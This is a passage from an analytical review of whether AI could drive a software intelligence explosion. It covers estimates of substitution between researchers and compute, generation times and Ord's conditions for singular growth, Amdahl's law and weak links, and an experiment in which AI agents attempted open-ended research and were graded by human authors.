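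Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion requires if the number of chips for experiments stays fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share has to be above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas have to get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

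### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, and wages from company accounts where possible and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They used Epoch's data on training runs and chip rental prices for computing. They then checked how much computing per employee rose as computing got cheaper relative to wages.

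The simplest version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that when the price of computing halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. On this estimate, labour and computing easily replace each other, so a fixed amount of computing does not cap the speed of research.

Their other version assumes that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are useful, and it gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments does nothing to speed up research.

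The same records can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using eight times as much computing per researcher. That looks like very easy substitution, with a σ of 3. But suppose the company's largest training run has also become eight times bigger. If an experiment has to be close to that size, each one costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company can run only as many per researcher as before. The higher price didn't reduce the number of experiments per researcher, so σ is 0. Something like this has happened in AI. Chips got much cheaper, but training runs grew faster than prices fell, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

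Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research computing was a press report that put OpenAI's research spending at a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. A different but constant ratio would give the same σ, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worst for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". They also couldn't separate researchers from other staff, and had to guess which chips each company was using.

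The high estimate also has problems. If raw computing were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but the result changed completely. And when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way, the estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means there is a cap again (roughly 300 times, with equal weights). The low estimate stayed near or below zero in every check.

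A year later, Whitfill and Wu, writing with Cunningham and other colleagues, called these findings inconclusive. That seems to me an accurate description of the numbers, since a σ of zero and a σ of 2.58 lead to opposite forecasts.

### Davidson's replies

Critics of the software-only explosion usually take their estimates of σ from other parts of the economy. Davidson puts those estimates at about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap AI research at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Epoch had used 0.7, from American manufacturing, which would cap it at between five and six times.

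Davidson doubts that such estimates are a good guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. Factories take years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers might need only days or weeks. His objection to extrapolating so far is hard to dispute, but it weakens every estimate of σ, including his own. His suggestion that automated researchers could reorganise within days or weeks is speculation.

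The economic data also concern the effect of adding workers, while automated researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Nobody has observed such a company, but the researchers' median guess was six times as fast. If they are right, better researchers alone would speed up progress as much as the manufacturing-based cap allows, so 0.7 must be too low for AI research.

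Davidson also finds the low caps implausible in themselves. He talked to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as designing better experiments and stopping bad ones early. After these conversations, he doubts that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's, and somewhat doubts that it is below 30. This comes close to assuming the answer, since the sceptics claim that the maximum is low. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

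His best reply is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then double, so effort doubles whatever σ is, and an explosion again requires only that r is above 1. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, which supports the premise.

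The reply fails if experiments have to use models close to the frontier. As a company's best models become more capable, it has to test ideas on more capable models too, and the number of experiments it can run at that level stays the same. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. He also expects researchers to learn what they need from smaller experiments.

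He estimates that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and that there is a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training rises by five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. Aschenbrenner forecasts the same increase but considers it much more likely.

### What small experiments can find

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives some support to the idea that small experiments are enough. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the pretraining (the main training stage) of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computing used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, a standard AI chip, and about half needed no more total computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, came from experiments on a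 single machine with eight older chips.

These figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to check that an idea holds up in large models. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Some of this growth in use may reflect researchers using whatever computing they have. Barnett points out that they would probably use less if chips were scarce.

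An experiment that uses little computing power can show that an idea helps without showing how much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Including other improvements described in the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

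They attribute most of the gap to the size of the models. When they compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, transformers needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach an easy standard and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain. Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

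This makes past software progress a poor guide to how fast software would improve with a fixed supply of chips. In one example, a developer trains a larger model each year using the same algorithm, a transformer with an add-on called mixture of experts. Efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays constant when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the add-on always gives the same twofold gain. The developer has had no new ideas, and the apparent progress would stop if the models stopped growing.

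Estimates of r would then be too high for a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work by Gundlach's team as showing that efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. If the small-scale rate were the right one for fixed hardware, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for OpenAI would drop from 0.96 to about 0.35, before any correction for σ. That is probably too low, because hardware in an explosion would be fixed at today's very large scale, and researchers could still look for new ideas that work at that scale.

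The result also weakens Davidson's historical argument. Algorithms may have kept improving, despite fewer near-frontier experiments, because the training runs themselves kept growing.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the figure of 352 extrapolates far beyond that size. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test changes in training data, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models appeared.

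Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar split in tests on small language models of two sizes. Improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Those that depend on scale made the smaller model worse and only matched the standard version in the larger one. A researcher who could test only on small models would probably have discarded them. The transformer is a counterexample, because the same team estimates that it was already 20 to 50 times as efficient as its rivals in the original experiments. Researchers can therefore find some of the biggest ideas with small experiments, but there is no good evidence on how many they would miss.

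### Chips to run the researchers

Automated researchers also need chips, so they compete with experiments for them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the chips needed to run AI researchers but leaves out the computing that experiments need. In the model, an explosion requires AI to take over more research tasks quickly enough and to do more work per chip quickly enough. If work per chip grows too slowly, a fixed number of chips can't keep up with the growing number of tasks. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations, and work per chip was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. Including the computing for experiments would presumably lower the 49%.

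### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and measuring how much each discovers. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. They admit that a test at frontier scale needs enough chips for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and computing at random. They also suggest two cheaper options, in which companies use AI agents in place of human researchers, or ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

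It would be hard to estimate σ precisely from the survey. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1, and few managers can judge output that finely. Increasing labour a hundredfold would distinguish the two values far more clearly, because output would rise 2-fold in the first case and 10-fold in the second. No company can hire that many people for an experiment, but it could run that many AI agents.

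Some tools for testing this now exist. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, every training run and evaluation counts against a budget, and work stops when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change the budget while keeping the problem the same. *TasteVal* (2026) instead fixes the budget at 40 hours on one H100 and compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments, while a separate coding agent does the programming. If better choices led to much better results on the same 40 hours, that would support Davidson's view that smarter experiments can replace additional computing power. Tests with budgets this small can't settle whether frontier-scale experiments are necessary, which is the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

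### When the supply of chips grows

The argument so far assumes a fixed number of chips, which is reasonable for a few months but not for several years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If σ is below 1 and labour is unlimited, research effort rises in proportion to the number of chips. The exponential growth rate of software efficiency then settles at r times that of the chip supply. If r is 1, software efficiency also grows 3.3-fold a year, close to the threefold growth that Ho and Whitfill used for recent language models. In this case, automation gives research a large one-off boost, after which progress returns to something like its present pace.

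AI could also speed up the growth of the chip supply. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, each with its own delay. The last column gives the paper's rough estimate of the chance that progress would accelerate if the loop were fully automated and ran without the other two.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
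|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and manufacturing processes | Many months to produce the new chips in quantity | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs factories, using robots | Years to build a chip factory | 80% |

Acceleration becomes more likely further down the table. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so the production loop needs only slightly better robots in each round to accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. The estimated chance of acceleration is 75% with software and chip technology together, and 90% with all three loops. These estimates are the authors' judgements and exclude the effects of regulation, war and other human obstacles.

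The supply of chips can also grow before robots build anything, because better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies, but they expect economic loops of this kind to be slower than the software loop.

A shortage of chips might therefore interrupt an explosion without ending it. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves very quickly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows down until better chips and new factories allow fast progress to resume. In their gradual scenario, there is no software explosion. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates as AI takes over the chip industry. In their rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips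 faster, so the slowdown never becomes noticeable.

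## How long each round of improvement takes

A better AI system can't help with research until it is finished. The generation time is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Ord argues in his Forethought paper that the generation time largely determines whether growth can become singular, and that the usual equations leave it out.

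### Steps and smooth curves

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so any gain in software efficiency speeds up research immediately. Real feedback loops move in steps. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. A smooth equation works well enough for steps that short, but if the loop includes training a large AI model, each step can last months.

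Whether capability grows continuously or in discrete rounds can make an enormous difference. Suppose capability A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each three-month round. The continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in three-month units, reaches infinity after exactly three months. In rounds, capability has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and after two years it is a number with 53 digits. It is still finite because only eight rounds fit into two years and each adds a finite amount. More generally, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time if the length of a round is fixed, or if it varies but never falls below some minimum, however large the gains per round become.

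The more familiar doubling time doesn't show this, because it combines the length of a round with the gain it brings. In the example, the doubling time falls from three months to about four days by the sixth round, although every round still takes three months. Someone tracking only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was close. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

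### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Ord proves that stepwise growth is singular exactly when it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite (he calls this the Zeno condition), and the gains must add up without limit (the boundlessness condition). If the generation times shrink too slowly, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so the gain by then is finite. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and A passes every level before then.

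Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough. If the first round takes a year and the nth takes 1/n years, a million rounds take about 14 years, a trillion take about 28, and the total grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n² years, all the rounds fit into less than 20 months. The roboticist Hans Moravec found this difference when he modelled computers that design faster computers. In his model, growth becomes infinite in a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

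One of Ord's examples shows how little the size of the gains matters to whether growth is singular. Process P takes 1/n years for its nth round and multiplies A by 2^A each time. Process Q takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. Only Q is singular, and it takes about a century to reach infinity. But if both start at 1, four rounds take just over two years in either process, and by then Q has reached about 3 while P has reached a number with 620 digits. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps very little in predicting how far AI will get in the next few years.

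### Solomonoff's example

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an early version of an explosion driven by shrinking generation times. In Ord's simplified retelling, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. The AI researchers run on those computers, so each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the result is the same series as in Yudkowsky's 1996 illustration:

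2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Solomonoff himself calculated a more gradual acceleration. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that people spent the same amount each year on adding artificial computer scientists to the human ones. Costs fell faster as the combined community grew. His equations reached infinity after 4.6 years with the highest spending he considered and 21.5 years with the lowest. He took the infinity to mean that the equations would break down, and expected the scientific community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

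Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The table compares Ord's version with and without this minimum.

| Doublings completed | Speed, as a multiple of the start | Years needed, no minimum | Years needed, three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 | 7.75 |

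The two columns are identical for the first three and three quarter years, so nobody could tell the cases apart by looking at growth during that time. After that, the minimum makes growth exponential again, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, speed would rise by only about 40% a year. The minimum keeps speed from becoming infinite, but it delays a thousandfold improvement by only 15 months. Without any help from AI, that improvement would take 20 years.

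### Seconds, months and decades

The real minimum time per round depends on the improvement loop. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. (A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.) Ord estimates that designing better pretraining takes months. Finding a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method chipmakers use to print the finest circuits, could take decades.

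Ord doubts that the very short loops could sustain an explosion. A scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also improves. He expects AI to shorten the slower loops substantially, but thinks each will eventually reach a minimum time. This is a judgement about engineering that doesn't follow from his theorem, but it is a modest one, because without a minimum the time needed to build a new generation of AI could eventually shrink to zero.

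### Training runs

In a software-only explosion, the most obvious lower limit on the length of each round is the time it takes to train a model. Eth and Davidson note that pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months in large data centres. They suggest that researchers could partly avoid the wait by working on prompts, scaffolds and short fine-tuning, or by modifying parts of an existing model.

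Researchers could also make the runs shorter. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Companies decide how long a run lasts partly by weighing computing costs against the value of finishing early. During an explosion, they would have a strong reason to finish sooner, because a model might be out of date within weeks. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

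Their argument is weaker where they claim that runs could approach zero length as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. Runs of 60, 45 and 37.5 days, and so on, could keep getting shorter forever without dropping below 30 days. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to keep shortening the runs while keeping r above 1. Any efficiency a company uses to finish a run early can't also be used to improve the model.

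Davidson tried to estimate the delay from retraining in another rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median estimate is that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, companies also have to halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace instead doubled with every doubling of software, a much more explosive case, retraining would make acceleration take twice as long. He assumes that a run needing half as much computing finishes in half the time. If training can't be spread across enough chips for that, retraining could slow progress much more.

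His simulations give longer delays. He assumes that when AI takes over research, training runs are still long and software is already doubling every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months the simulated explosion then takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
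|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies have already cut training runs to a month or less, or can improve AI a great deal without retraining. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes companies shorten their runs gradually as AI takes over the work, whereas the handover in the simulations is too sudden to give them time to do so.

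These simulations still leave out the generation time in Ord's sense. Davidson assumes the AI retrains continuously, so the automated researchers get slightly better with each day of training instead of having to wait for a finished model. That is why the simulated growth can still reach infinity. The figures are useful for comparing long and short training runs, but they don't show what happens once the runs can't get any shorter.

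In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) keeps a fixed delay in his equations. He defines a reproduction number, similar in role to k in a reactor, that compares how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity with how much harder further progress becomes. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next. However fast the research becomes, they can be multiplied by the reproduction number only once per delay. With a delay of six months, which Burtsev considers plausible, a reproduction number of 2 allows at most fourfold amplification a year, and a reproduction number of 1.1 allows at most 21%.

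The transition can still be very fast with a fixed delay. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from his marker for AGI to his marker for superintelligence in 0.45 years, despite a six-month delay. Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, so he chose a value for illustration, and the result isn't a forecast.

### Four phases of an explosion

If generation times have a minimum, Ord thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

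1. Human researchers set the pace, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more of the research and each round gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Research is fully automated and the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the exponential turns out to have been part of an S-curve.

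Growth in the third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round only added a fixed amount, capability would rise in a straight line. Ord finds constant multiplication quite plausible, but he has no data on it. It also doesn't fit well with a returns parameter (r) above 1, because a larger and better AI workforce would then achieve a bigger percentage improvement in a round of the same length.

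For example, suppose λ−β is 0.5 again, Jones's equation is applied in three-month steps, and the first step doubles capability. After five steps, capability has risen about 740-fold, compared with 32-fold if every step only doubled it. So a minimum generation time produces the machine-speed exponential only if something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, stops the gains per round from growing. Capability could also reach a low ceiling during the second phase, and then the third would never happen.

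### What measurements can show

Whether a smooth equation reaches infinity depends on the total time needed for all future gains. Later changes in speed can offset slow or fast progress over any one stretch. The conditions for stepwise growth also depend on every future round. Ord therefore warns that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way.

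A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee that capability will reach infinity at some date. If monthly growth kept climbing as in Ord's example, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, capability would rise about 300-fold in a year but stay finite however long the pattern continued. Ord still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at how r is changing, and at how quickly and how far companies can shorten the generation time. When r is close to 1, he expects the measurements to be too noisy to help much.

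The warning applies most strongly to singular growth, which depends on what happens all the way to infinity, whereas forecasting a thousandfold improvement requires knowing only about the next ten doublings. Measurements of r and of training times are direct evidence about the first few of those doublings, but how far they will hold is still a matter of judgment.

Burtsev adds that fast progress is a poor test of whether AI improvements are amplifying themselves. A company with enough money, chips and researchers could progress quickly even with a reproduction number below 1, while improvements at a company just above 1 could amplify themselves too slowly for anyone to notice. He recommends measuring how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity over several development cycles, and how quickly further progress gets harder.

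Even without a singularity, Ord's tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Training times affect how easily that could happen. In early 2025, according to Davidson, leading models took about three months to train and came out one to two years apart. If AI reduced all other work to almost nothing, companies could release new models four to eight times as often. To progress ten times as fast, they would also have to shorten training runs or improve each new model more.

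## Data, and the work AI cannot yet do

Davidson's limit on how often companies could release new models follows from a general rule that also applies to any part of AI research people still have to do.

### Amdahl's law

Computer architects call this rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is

1/((1−p) + p/s)

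If AI does 90 hours of a 100-hour project ten times faster, those hours shrink to 9, but the other 10 remain. The project then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did the 90 hours instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so it can never get more than 10 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up in these and other cases.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
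|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

To speed up research tenfold, as Aschenbrenner forecast, AI would have to take over tasks that fill at least 90% of researchers' working time, unless researchers also found ways to reduce the remaining work. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster than people, raising that to 100 times faster would less than double the overall speed. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 99% of the work would produce the same gain.

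The formula assumes that research always needs the same steps in the same proportions. With p at 50%, it gives the same results as a σ of 0.5 gave for labour and computing power.

### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, the economist behind the growth equation, makes a similar argument about whole economies. He calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Part of the reason, according to the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

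*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) turns the idea into a model. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plenty of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. In the paper's simplest example, output is infinite for every task except one, so total output equals the output of that task.

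In the model, firms automate a task when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch brings no immediate gain. Gains come later because machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

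The model also includes a feedback loop, in which automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and new ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with about 2% over the last 150 years. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. The model therefore allows an explosion, but weak links delay it for decades even in the fast case.

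These dates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks that weak links explain most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about how soon automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The economy would double in a little under six years at 13% growth, and in less than three at 30%.

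AI could also progress very fast while the economy grows slowly. According to the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. To improve its models, a company has to automate AI research, not nursing or plumbing. People do that research mostly on computers, and it probably has fewer weak links than the economy as a whole.

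### When the remaining share shrinks

One reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that AI keeps taking over more of the work. Suppose AI does 90% of a job instantly and takes over one more percentage point every year. The maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times after five years, 50 times after eight and 100 times after nine. After ten years AI does the whole job and the limit disappears. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, so years of modest speed-ups wouldn't show that larger ones were impossible.

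*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes this point about the economy. Automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so anyone who thinks full automation is possible will struggle to describe a future without explosive growth. The review also considers the opposite view, that automation might happen too slowly to cause explosive growth. That would happen only if AI that can do everything needed far more computing power and data than AI that starts to speed up growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a more recent model in which growth can become singular despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

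One percentage point a year is only an example. The tasks left at the end are likely to be the hardest, and the last percentage point could take longer than the ten before it. Until AI can do them, people may remain valuable even if agents can carry out research on their own. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites the economist Tom Cunningham's point that agents can run into diminishing returns, in which case a company should spend money first on agents and then on people.

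Researchers can also reorganise their work around whatever AI can't do. Suppose a project takes nine days of programming and one day of a senior researcher's judgement. Once AI does the programming instantly, the researcher can finish one project a day. If she spends only half a day on each, she can finish two a day. Her decisions will be worse, but total output rises as long as each project keeps more than half its value. Jones and Tonetti allow for something like this in their model, where people invent new procedures for old tasks, as farmers did when they moved from hand tools to ploughs and then to GPS-guided tractors.

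People and AI can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) guesses that when a company's AI systems can make as much research progress alone as its human researchers can, the two together would progress perhaps ten times as fast as either could alone. So research might speed up a lot while people still do an important part of it.

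### Two unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research measure how well an agent can improve its score on a fixed metric, not whether it can choose what to investigate or judge whether the evidence is good enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test those parts as well. They gave an AI agent the main question of an unpublished paper, so it couldn't look up the answer. The paper's own authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

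They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The question in one was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its parameters. The goal of the other was a detector that warns when a model for tabular data, such as medical or financial records, has become less accurate because the data have changed.

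Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments, and full web access. The papers' authors helped set the budgets.

The authors rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. He called this a "proof by example" fallacy and also found no original positive contribution. Both reviewers thought the writing obscured what mattered.

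The engineering went much better. The agents debugged rented hardware, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both reviewers. People stepped in to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' own first ideas, but gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests, mostly with handpicked or artificial data. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again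 with a new approach, although both left more than half of their model credits unspent. They also ignored the page limit, so the conference would have rejected both papers without a review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, the company's software for running agents. This agent did better in finding a real dataset, but it again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

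Two projects are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Even if agents could answer half of all such questions, they would have a one-in-four chance of failing both. The logs are better evidence of why the agents failed, because the agents made much the same mistakes with both models.

There are other reasons for caution. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

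They also don't know how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. Improving well-defined scores may be enough. Even with people in charge, agents like these could still save a lot of time. If engineering took 80% of the time on a project and agents did it instantly, the project could go five times faster, by Amdahl's law.

### Losses in the loop

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, gives reasons to expect human judgement to remain a limit. Lambert agrees that AI models already help build their successors, but he expects the process to become less efficient as companies add agents and computing power, so progress looks closer to a straight line than an exponential.

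Some of the loss comes from working on goals that are too narrow. Agents can reduce a model's error on a test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. Developers have to balance many goals at once. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things.

Each additional agent also helps less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas. Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same trouble soon. He says a smaller source of friction is that people in AI companies compete over computing power and are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

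If friction removed the same share of each gain, though, progress would be slower but still exponential. Suppose each round of improvement would make AI 50% better, but friction removes a third of that gain. Each round then makes AI 33% better, and after ten rounds it is 18 times as good instead of 58 times. Progress would be linear only if the losses grew from round to round. Lambert thinks they will, because leading models keep getting more complex, but he supports this with examples from his experience rather than measurements. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence against linear progress, although a temporary boost would look the same.

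Lowering estimates of r to account for Lambert's point could also count the same obstacle twice, because those estimates already reflect how much human researchers repeat one another's work. A lower estimate is justified only if agents duplicate more work than people do. That seems likely for copies of a single model, but nobody has measured how much more they duplicate.

### Why mathematics and code came first

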